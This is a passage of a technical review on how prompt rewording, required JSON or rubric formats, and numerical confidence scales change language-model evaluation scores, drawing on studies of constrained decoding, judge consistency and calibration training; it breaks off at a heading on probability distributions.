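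*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) reports the largest recent difference between prompts. GPT-5.4 had to decide whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. It was right on 53.9 percent of 154 clauses with a benchmark's standard prompt, which includes solved examples, and on 92.9 percent with a shorter prompt and no examples. With the standard prompt, it answered "yes" to nearly every clause, so the scoring program was not at fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96 and 97 percent with the standard prompt, so an evaluator who used only that prompt would have badly underrated GPT-5.4.

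The examples that should have provided practice may have lowered the score in this case, although the shorter prompt also differed in other ways. Simpson and colleagues work for a company developing a rival system, but this result favours GPT-5.4. They saw similarly low scores on four other classification tasks and did not test whether the shorter prompt would raise those too.

Some rewordings change the reasoning that a question requires. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used puzzles about which objects are in front of or behind others. Reordering the statements changed GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Also rewriting the statements, for example by turning "A is in front of B" into "B is behind A", lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2. The answer stays the same, but the model has to convert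 the relations before it can combine them, so the drop reflects more than sensitivity to format.

Individual answers remain less stable than averages. When the same study added irrelevant statements to the puzzles, 14.8 percent of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6 percent went from wrong to right, so its score barely changed. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether 1,000 work tasks were exposed to automation. Three rewordings of the instructions changed between 11 and 16 percent of its judgements. A researcher who needs only an average may be able to ignore such changes, but anyone using the model to decide individual cases cannot.

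## Answers that must fit JSON fields or a rubric

Evaluators often dictate the structure of the reply as well as the wording of the prompt. Software that calls a language model usually needs the answer in a fixed structure, most often JSON. A reply to a school mathematics problem might have to look like this:

```
{"reason": "3 boxes of 12 make 36, and 36 - 5 = 31.", "answer": 31}
```

Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether this requirement makes models reason worse, and about which part of it does the damage.

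### Requesting a structure and enforcing it

The simplest way to get an answer that fits JSON fields is to describe the fields in the prompt and rely on the model to comply. Constrained decoding instead enforces the structure while the model writes. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A program sets the probability of any token that would break the structure to zero and rescales the others so they add up to 1. Suppose the answer field must hold a number, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "about", 0.3 to "31" and 0.2 to "41". Blocking "about" raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

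Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions this cannot lower accuracy. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t, given that the model has written the correct answer up to that point. In the example, Z is 0.5. For an answer of T tokens,

P(correct with constraint) = P(correct without it) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Z is never greater than 1, so the chance of a correct answer stays the same or rises. The proof assumes that the rules permit the correct answer, and that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer are the same in both cases. It also assumes that the scorer marks a right answer in the wrong form as wrong, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the scorer accepts "thirty-one" too. It also doesn't hold when the rules cover the reasoning as well as the answer, because they may then exclude good lines of reasoning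 along with bad ones.

### *Let Me Speak Freely?* and the reply to it

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They compared free text with two kinds of JSON. In one, the prompt asked for JSON with a reasoning field and an answer field. The other used JSON mode, a setting that makes a model return JSON. The tasks included GSM8K; Last Letter, a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of several names; and DDXPlus, which asks for a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases. A second language model extracted the answers from the responses to limit errors in reading them.

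| Model and task | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, DDXPlus | 41.6% | 60.3% | 84.9% |

JSON mode sharply lowered Gemini's scores on the letter puzzle but doubled its score on diagnosis. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps with classification tasks such as diagnosis because it narrows the possible answers.

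The order of the fields explains much of the damage on Last Letter. For the names Nora, Felix, Ingrid and Tom, a model could write either of these:

```
{"reason": "Nora: a, Felix: x, Ingrid: d, Tom: m", "answer": "axdm"}
{"answer": "axdm", "reason": "Nora: a, Felix: x, Ingrid: d, Tom: m"}
```

A model writes from left to right, so in the first version it can copy the answer from its own working, but in the second it has to give all four letters before working any of them out. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 put the answer first in every reply to this task. Its score of 1.8 percent therefore shows how well it did without written reasoning, and is weak evidence of its skill with JSON.

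Will Kurt works for .txt, which makes Outlines, a software library for constrained decoding. Kurt objects in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts were unequal. The free-text prompt for Llama 3 8B specified the answer's format. The corresponding JSON-mode prompt told the model to use "the tool" without describing any tool, and mentioned neither JSON nor the fields, so a person could not have followed it either.

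Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, including a solved example in the required structure for Last Letter. Constrained decoding then scored slightly higher on all three: 78 percent against 77 on GSM8K, 77 against 73 on Last Letter, and 44 against 41 on a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects. These leads are weak evidence of a benefit. Last Letter has only 150 questions, so a 4-point lead is six answers, and Kurt's rules limited each answer to four capital letters, which ruled out some wrong answers. Kurt's employer also has a commercial interest in the result. But reading the original prompt is enough to see its fault.

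Tam and colleagues' own data also suggest that JSON itself did little harm. When they asked for JSON without prescribing any fields, GPT-3.5 scored 74.7 percent on GSM8K, close to its free-text score. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0 percent without prescribed fields and 23.4 percent with them, but about 60 percent of its replies with prescribed fields contained parsing errors.

### Why structured answers lose accuracy

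In their study of the "format tax", Lee and colleagues ran the same prompts with and without constrained decoding to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open models on three reasoning benchmarks in four formats, for a total of 72 combinations. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of these, and in 36 of the 39 the effect was present even when the prompt only asked for the format. On average, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. Most of the loss remained even with solved examples and explicit descriptions of the structure, so practice within the prompt was not enough to eliminate it.

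Structured formats may turn some right answers wrong partly because models reason less when using them. The structured reply was shorter than the free one in 71 percent of the paired observations. Right answers turned wrong most often where the format changed the reply's length most, whether by shortening or lengthening it.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite split on 200 GSM8K problems. Asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly or even raised them, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that constrained decoding did at least as well as unconstrained decoding when the prompt and the required format were the same. Reasoning inside a JSON field could still be worse than reasoning freely and converting the answer afterwards.

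Their largest gains, of up to 17.4 points, came from rules about the content of the answer. On Last Letter, for example, the program accepted only answers of exactly four letters. A company can use such a rule to improve its product with almost no effort. In an evaluation, the rule gives the model a hint that it would not get in a free-text test, so the two scores no longer measure the same thing.

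Some of the disagreement comes from differences in task difficulty. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested four commercial models and found that requesting JSON changed their GSM8K scores by at most 4 points. Some models lost much more on hard competition mathematics. As a control, Fan also tried a long prompt that asked for the same parts as the JSON version, such as known values, approach and checked steps, but let the model answer in prose. This shows how much of the loss comes from the longer instructions.

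| Model | Short prompt, free text | Long prompt, prose | Long prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Most of Haiku's loss came from the limit of 2,048 tokens, which almost half of its JSON replies reached. Raising the limit to 8,192 increased its score to 84.0 percent. GPT-4o-mini never reached the original limit, and the higher one increased its score by only about 2 points.

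The program could parse every reply that the models completed, so syntax errors do not explain the losses. In the formula from the first section, *f* was close to 1 and *a* fell. Fan argues that filling in an elaborate structure competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity. In support of this, GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3 percent with a simpler structure that had a single field for reasoning, and 59.0 percent in free text. GPT-4o also did about as well with that structure as in free text, but its score dropped from 59 to 17 percent when Fan removed the reasoning field and left only the answer.

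The capacity account has weak points. Fan's structures differed in length, number of fields and nesting at once, so the experiment does not show which of these matters. In later reruns with the elaborate structure, Sonnet scored 60 and 63 percent instead of 93. Fan attributes this to a change in the provider's service, but the lower scores make it less certain that the structure leaves Sonnet unaffected. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on a harder set of 133 problems, a difference that could be due to chance.

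### Whether training on a format removes the loss

The newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when merely asked for a format. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to training on structured output, because the developers do not release the details. When constrained decoding enforced XML, a notation that marks fields with tags, one of these models, GPT-5.4-nano, solved 29.5 percent of a set of competition problems. The older GPT-5-nano solved 86.7 percent on the same prompt. GPT-5.4-nano often wrote a placeholder where the answer belonged. Enforcing JSON did not hurt it in this way. Lee and colleagues think its training concentrated on JSON and did not carry over to other notations.

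The clearest test before and after training comes from Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*. It concerns a simpler requirement than JSON. GPT-3.5 answered MMLU questions and had to mark its final answer in one of seven ways, such as bold type, double square brackets or triple quotation marks. To keep failures of form apart from wrong answers, Do and colleagues estimated accuracy as

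estimated accuracy = share of replies both correct and in the right format / share in the right format

If 60 percent of all replies follow the format and 45 percent both follow it and are correct, the estimated accuracy is 45/60, or 75 percent. This is the formula from the first section with *g* set to zero and solved for *a*. The estimate assumes the model would be right equally often in the replies that broke the format, which is wrong if the model breaks the format mainly on hard questions.

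Before training, the model's estimated accuracy had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across the seven formats (a variance of 235.33). Do and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 6,500 questions from MMLU's auxiliary training data, with more examples of the formats in which it had done badly. The standard deviation fell to less than 1 point (a variance of 0.71), and the share of replies in the right format rose from 73 to nearly 100 percent. Putting five solved examples in the prompt raised that share only to 85 percent and reduced the variance less.

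Practice therefore almost eliminated the differences between these formats. It may have taught more than the formats, since the training questions resembled the test questions. A control group trained on the same questions in a single format would have shown how much the variety of formats contributed. The estimates also become more reliable when more replies follow the format, so some of the original variance may have been noise.

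*STAGE* (2026) reports training a model to turn a source text into a JSON object that fits a given description. Training raised the share of objects that exactly matched the reference by 36 points and the accuracy of field values by 22 points. Adding constrained decoding to the trained model did not improve exact matches further. The rise in value accuracy suggests that the model got better at extracting information as well as at producing JSON, but the reported comparison includes no free-text version of the task that could separate the two.

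These results do not show whether training would remove the loss that Lee and colleagues measured. Researchers could test this directly by training a model to answer easy questions on unrelated subjects in JSON, then testing it on hard mathematics in both JSON and free text. If practice with the format removed the loss, the JSON score would rise towards the free-text score, which would stay the same.

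### Judging work against a rubric

A rubric lists criteria for judging a piece of work, with score levels for each. Applying one takes more than following a fixed syntax, because the respondent has to turn an opinion into a number and know what separates a 3 from a 4. Grading models, also called judges, increasingly do this scoring.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured whether a judge reaches the same verdict when its instruction is reworded without changing the meaning. They tested 25 judges on a benchmark of 880 human-labeled items. One of the benchmark's tasks, coherence, amounts to a rubric with one criterion and five levels.

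| Task | Items | Possible answers | Average agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement accurate? | 250 | Yes or no | 0.057 |
| How coherent is the summary? | 250 | 1 to 5 | 0.181 |
| Which passage is more relevant? | 250 | A or B | 0.034 |
| Which response is better? | 130 | A or B | 0.045 |

Each item comes with two instructions. In one pair, the first asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second whether it is "accurate", and both require a yes or a no. A judge may answer the two differently merely because its answers vary from one run to the next. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore sent each instruction twice and calculated

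effect of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

Claude Haiku gave the same coherence score 99.8 percent of the time when the instruction was repeated exactly and 79.2 percent of the time when it was reworded, a drop of 20.6 percentage points.

The subtraction can also make a noisy judge look stable. Let pₖ be the probability that a judge gives score k under the first wording, and qₖ the probability under the second. For a single item, the expected effect is

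−½ Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²

If a judge always gives a 4 under one wording and a 3 under the other, the effect of the wording is −1. If a noisy judge gives a 4 with probability 0.6 under the first wording and 0.4 under the second, and otherwise gives a 3, the effect is only −0.2, even though its usual score also changes from 4 to 3. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusions from results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90 percent of the time. One DeepSeek judge lost only 0.002 on coherence, but it repeated its score just 63 percent of the time.

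The formula gives a negative number whenever the wording makes any difference, so the size of the effect matters more than whether it differs from zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues set 0.02 as the smallest loss that matters in practice. Judges from the same company tend to behave alike, and after an adjustment for this, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above 0.02.

The method works only if the paired instructions mean the same thing. A program checked that both call for the same set of answers and that neither reverses the question, but no independent person or model judged whether the 40 pairs are equivalent. An earlier version of the benchmark always put the better candidate first, so a judge that chose A every time looked perfect. The current version presents each pair of candidates in both orders.

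### Five levels or two

A five-point scale has more adjacent answers for a judge to switch between than a yes-or-no question does. To measure this effect, Bellibatlu and colleagues regrouped the coherence scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3). The average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, which is still the largest of the four but only about 1.3 times the loss on factual accuracy. About three-fifths of the effect came from the number of points on the scale, though a different dividing line could give a different share. The judges still answered on five points, so the analysis does not show how they would have answered if asked to choose between high and low.

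Invalid answers caused little of the instability. When rating coherence, no judge gave an unreadable reply more than 1 percent of the time. Most of the changes were by a single point. The judges could write a number from 1 to 5, but they did not consistently give a summary the same one.

### What graded examples could teach

Evaluators can add graded examples, which are pieces of work with the scores they should receive, to a prompt. These may teach an AI judge the answer format or the scoring standard. If the judge writes "fairly coherent" instead of a number, it needs to learn the format, and examples on any subject would help. If it gives 2, 3 and 4 to summaries that experts score 3, 4 and 5, it has the format and the order right but its standard is too strict, so it needs examples that those experts have scored for coherence.

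An experiment could separate the effect of practice with the scale from the effect of learning the rubric's standard by testing judges with no examples, with examples from an unrelated five-point rubric, and with examples from the rubric in use. Any improvement from the unrelated examples would come mainly from practice with the scale, and any further improvement with the rubric's own examples would come mainly from learning the standard. JudgeSense varied the wording of instructions, not the amount of practice, so it doesn't show how large either effect would be. Its judges almost always gave a valid coherence score, which suggests that most of any gain in coherence scoring would come from learning the standard.

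Human raters are usually trained in both the scoring format and the standard to apply. Examination markers learn the mark scheme, score sample scripts and compare their marks with agreed ones before they start. This is meant to change the markers' standards, because the examiners want everyone to apply the same one. A survey researcher asking for people's own opinions would have to avoid changing respondents' standards. Similarly, whether graded examples improve or distort a model's scores depends on whether the evaluator wants the model's own judgement or an imitation of particular experts.

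Agreed standards also have limits as a measure of accuracy. In JudgeSense, the correct coherence score is the rounded average of three experts' ratings. The most accurate judge matched it on 45.2 percent of summaries, while always answering 4 would have matched it on 34.8 percent. How poor that result is depends on how often a single trained expert would match the average.

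## Confidence reported on a numerical scale

A model's reported confidence is easier to check than a judge's 1-to-5 rating of a summary. The rating has no exact standard to meet, but evaluators can compare confidence with how often the model is right. Explaining a mismatch is harder than detecting one, because the model may be poor at assessing its own answers, or only at expressing that assessment as a number.

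Verbalized confidence is the figure a model writes next to its answer. It differs from the probability the model assigns to the answer internally. When the answer is written out, that probability is split among wordings, so "2,850 km" may get a low probability even if the model puts nearly all its probability on that length for the Danube, because "about 2,850 kilometres" would do as well. Verbalized confidence avoids this problem and works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. But the model picks "95" the same way it picks any other text, so a habit of writing that number can affect the reported confidence.

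### Measuring calibration and separation

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and calculates

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

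Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get seven right:

| Model | Reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 70% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| C | 90% on six (all right), 50% on four (one right) | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a reader tell which answers to trust. Model C is less well calibrated but much more useful. The last column shows this difference as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the reports don't separate right from wrong answers at all.

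Even a high AUROC doesn't prove that a model has examined its answers. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that sets confidence by the question's difficulty and ignores the answer. The rule had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

A measure called meta-d′, from the psychology of perception, also captures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, choose a cut-off and count every report above it as high confidence. If H is the share of right answers with high confidence and F is the share of wrong ones, then

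meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If 84 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong answers have high confidence, meta-d′ is about 0.99 − 0, or roughly 1. If the two shares are equal, it is zero.

### Favourite numbers and odd ranges

Dai and Wang tested six main models on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The prompt asked for confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). Each model's three most frequent values made up between 78 and 92 percent of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68 percent of its answers, but only 79 percent of those were right. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85 percent of those answers were right.

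Dai and Wang then changed the top of the scale to 5, 10, 20 or 50 and converted all reports to a common 0–1 range. All six models, and a seventh added as a check, did best on the 0–20 scale. The main measure is meta-d′ divided by d′, a ratio meant to adjust for task difficulty. It rose from 0.92 on the 0–100 scale to 0.95 on the 0–20 scale for GPT-5.2, and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick.

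This advantage is less certain than the clustering because it depends on how the reports are scored. The cut-offs were 0.9 and 0.95 of the range, so on a 0–10 scale only a 10 exceeds either of them. A model that writes 9 for good answers and 6 for doubtful ones therefore gets no credit for the difference. Dai and Wang's formulas also derive both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence reports, whereas d′ normally measures skill at the task itself.

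The apparent improvement in calibration has a similar weakness, because most of it came from where the bins' edges lay. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 on the 0–100 scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale when the bins had equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 when every bin held the same number of answers. Maverick's results followed the same pattern.

The most informative results come from scales that models have probably rarely encountered. The table shows the models with the highest and lowest ratios on the standard scale. A report counts as out of range if it falls outside the permitted range by more than 5 percent of the scale's width.

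| Model | Scale | Multiples of 5 | Out of range | meta-d′ / d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 94.2% | 0.0% | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–97 | 89.1% | 0.5% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–73 | 76.8% | 1.8% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3–38 | 58.3% | 8.6% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0–100 | 95.3% | 0.0% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0–97 | 92.8% | 1.2% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0–73 | 82.6% | 5.8% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3–38 | 68.4% | 21.2% | 0.40 |

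Only 7 of the 36 whole numbers from 3 to 38 are multiples of five, yet most of each model's reports were multiples of five. The models also adapted badly to a scale from 60 to 100, on which 60 meant no confidence. Their reports stayed close to the top, and GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69.

### Habit or poor self-knowledge

The results on odd ranges suggest that models choose confidence numbers out of habit. A model's knowledge of its own accuracy should not depend on whether the scale ends at 97 or 100, but all six models did slightly worse with 97. In two open models, Dai and Wang also found that multiples of five held over 90 percent of the top five candidate numbers' combined probability on the 0–100 scale, compared with under 70 percent on the 0–20 scale. They attribute this preference to the frequency of round numbers in training text, which is plausible, but they did not measure that frequency.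 *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that verbalized confidence may be learned rhetoric rather than a sign of internal uncertainty.

However, a preference for round numbers doesn't have to make the reports less informative, as long as the model gives high numbers mainly to right answers. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to report confidence, with and without a little random noise in the target figures. On trivia questions, the model used 81 different values after training with noise and only 12 after training without it. Across three question sets, AUROC was 0.76 with noise and 0.77 without, and ECE was 0.04 with noise and 0.05 without.

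To find out whether a model lacks self-knowledge or fails to report it, researchers can compare its reports with its internal signals. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, did this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model's verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, close to chance. A measure based on how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens had an AUROC of 0.70. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activations, had an AUROC of up to 0.84. So the model contained a good deal of information about its accuracy that its reports left out. But the probe had learned from examples of right and wrong answers, so its result doesn't show that the model itself could use the information.

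In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that models stored a confidence signal at a position next to the answer and retrieved it when they reported their confidence. The models used the same position across several prompt formats and datasets. If the signal exists before the model chooses a number, an unusual scale may mainly disrupt the model's ability to convert the signal into a number, which practice could improve.

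### Reworded requests and the model's own answers

Xia and colleagues measured how much a model's confidence changes when the prompt is reworded but the answer keeps its meaning. They tested 11 models and 10 ways of estimating confidence, including verbalized confidence. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation across prompts. If a model reports 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 under three wordings, the standard deviation is about 0.04 and the score is 0.96.

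Most of the methods were robust to rewording. The more common fault was that confidence hardly changed when the same question received an answer with a different meaning, so the estimate reflected the question more than the answer. More practice with the numbers would not obviously fix this, because a model can use a scale fluently and still give a right and a wrong answer the same rating.

Confidence can also depend on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six instruction-trained models MMLU questions, each with one of its four options given as the answer. They placed the answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked how likely it was to be correct. On a percentage scale, the models were on average 18 points more confident when the answer appeared to be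 their own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. Both cases used the same scale, so difficulty with percentages can't explain the difference.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared these models with their base versions, which have had much less practice at answering requests. The base versions' percentages had a lower ECE in all six cases, but ECE is a misleading measure here of whether practice makes confidence reports worse. The models rated all four options, only one of which was right, so even random percentages would have an ECE of about 0.31. Five of the six base models had a higher ECE than that. The instruction-trained models did worse still, largely because they gave high ratings to wrong options.

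### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives a model 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so it never pays to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the squared error of the confidence report:

reward = z − (q − z)²

Here q is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

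p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average score is highest when the reported confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is right, p. That maximum is p². If p is 0.7, reporting 0.70 scores 0.49 on average, while reporting 0.95 scores 0.43. Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence.

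Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. On new questions from that set, the model's ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was about the same. The gain partly carried over to six other question sets, including mathematics and science, where ECE averaged 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the base model, and AUROC was 0.68, up from 0.54. Lowering all confidence reports equally could reduce ECE but would not raise AUROC, so the model must also have become better at separating right from wrong answers.

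Extra reasoning explains only a small part of the improvement. The trained model normally wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before it gave a confidence score. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis, its ECE on the new subjects rose only from 0.21 to 0.26. Their main experiments tested the model only on the scale used in training.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that this kind of training has little effect on confidence values a model rarely writes, because the training signal for each value is proportional to how often the model writes it. Before training, fewer than 5 percent of the confidence reports from the three models they examined were below 0.5. Qwen3-8B's reports still clustered at a few high values after training with the reward of Damani and colleagues. Its accuracy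 was 39.1 percent lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

To solve this, they have the model practice using the whole scale before reinforcement learning begins. They collect 50 responses to each question and set the target confidence for each response halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that it writes low figures as often as high ones.

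On eight question sets outside mathematics, this practice alone cut ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's reported confidence matched its accuracy more closely overall but was slightly worse at separating right from wrong answers. We would expect this if the model had learned to use the lower part of the scale without learning to judge its answers on new subjects. On mathematics, the subject of the training questions, AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.80, so the model seems to have learned more there than how to use the scale.

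Adding this practice before reinforcement learning improved the final result. On the sets outside mathematics, ECE fell from 0.31 with only Damani and colleagues' reward to 0.18 with both steps, and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71. Wang and colleagues also tried four answer formats, including the digits 0 to 9 and the words low, medium and high. They trained and tested a separate model on each, so the results show that the method works with several scales, but not that skill with one carries over to another. Another successor, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), improved calibration in several model families, but it used a scale from 0 to 1 in both training and evaluation.

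### A failed experiment and its rescue

Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to report the information missing from its confidence figures. His preregistered plan was to ask the model each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and convert the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for ten. He planned to keep only questions whose most frequent answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers.

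The experiment failed. AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and accuracy fell by 7.6 points. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low targets, so the model could do well in training by writing 95 every time.

Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter, a step outside the registered plan, and AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.77. To check whether practice in writing percentages after answers was enough to explain the rise, he trained another copy on the same answers and confidence figures, but shuffled the figures among the questions. That copy's AUROC was 0.50. The improvement therefore required figures that matched the model's chance of being right.

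The rescued model reported a confidence of either 5 or 95 percent for 992 of 1,000 answers. About 22 percent of the answers it rated at 5 percent were right, as were 77 percent of those it rated at 95 percent, so both ratings were off by about 18 points. It had learned to roughly separate answers that were probably right from those that were probably wrong. Its accuracy was again lower than before training.

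The gain was smaller in a new subject area, where AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.62 on 498 MMLU questions. Accuracy also rose, from 54 to 77 percent, which training on 2,000 trivia questions can hardly explain. The training had changed how the model laid out its replies, and Cacioli used a different program to read them, so the figures before and after may not be comparable. The shuffled copy does little to settle this, because the program could read only 66 of its 498 replies. Cacioli did not test the model on another scale.

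### Confidence in a format the model has not practised

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, came closest to testing a scale that models had not practised. They fine-tuned three small open models to report percentages on HotpotQA questions, using a version of the Brier score as the training objective. Then they asked the models to rate their confidence as high, medium or low, which the training had not covered. The table shows AUROC averaged over HotpotQA and four question sets not used in training.

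| Model | Percentages, before | Percentages, after | Words, before | Words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The models improved about as much when they gave their confidence in words as when they gave percentages. If they had learned only which numbers to write, they should not have improved with words. This is the best evidence that such training can improve how a model judges its answers, or at least its access to a judgement it already makes. However, the result varied by subject, and on one of the new question sets Ministral's ratings in words were no better than chance after training.

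Calibration carried over less well. Li and colleagues could not calculate it for the three words, because "medium" has no agreed probability. They also asked the Llama model to express its uncertainty in its own words, and used GPT-4o to translate phrases such as "I'm fairly certain" into percentages. ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.15 with free wording, while the trained model's ECE was 0.11 when it gave percentages itself. Telling right answers from wrong ones may be a more general skill than choosing an accurate percentage.

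Steyvers and colleagues found much less transfer when they changed the task as well as the scale. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to give a confidence figure for a single answer, then asked the models which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence figures improved somewhat on new subjects, with AUROC up by 0.05 on questions about law, medicine and common misconceptions. But its choices between questions did not improve, and training it on those choices did not improve its confidence figures. Llama's results were similar. Training on both tasks together gave better confidence figures on new subjects than training on confidence figures alone.

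These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Li and colleagues. A model that replaces "90 percent" with "high" can be expressing the same judgement. Choosing between two questions requires a different judgement, because the model has to assess both before it has answered either.

Some comparisons can't separate the effect of training from that of the format. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training, measured from written reports, and 0.73 after training, measured with a linear probe. The gap between Gemma's reports and its probe shows that switching from reports to a probe can make a large difference by itself.

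None of these studies trained a model on one numerical scale and tested it on another. A study could train a model to report confidence from 0 to 100, then compare it with an untrained copy on Dai and Wang's 3–38 scale. If the model had learned only to write suitable percentages, its reports on the new scale would separate right from wrong answers no better than the copy's, as measured by AUROC. If it had learned to judge its answers but still had trouble with the new numbers, its AUROC would be higher than the copy's, but many of its reports would still be round numbers or out of range.

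## Histograms and other probability distributions from language models

A confidence figure attaches one number to one answer, but some questions need a set of probabilities, such as a histogram of next year's inflation or the way a country's people divide on a moral issue. Evaluators increasingly ask for such distributions because a single answer can leave out a lot of information. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bangladesh, where 70.1 percent of survey respondents called army rule "very bad" in 1996 and 38.9 percent did in 2018. "Very bad" was the most common answer both times, so a test that scored only the most common answer would miss the drop. In the paper's data, the most common answer stayed the same in 68.2 percent of the cases where opinion shifted.

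### One survey question, three routes

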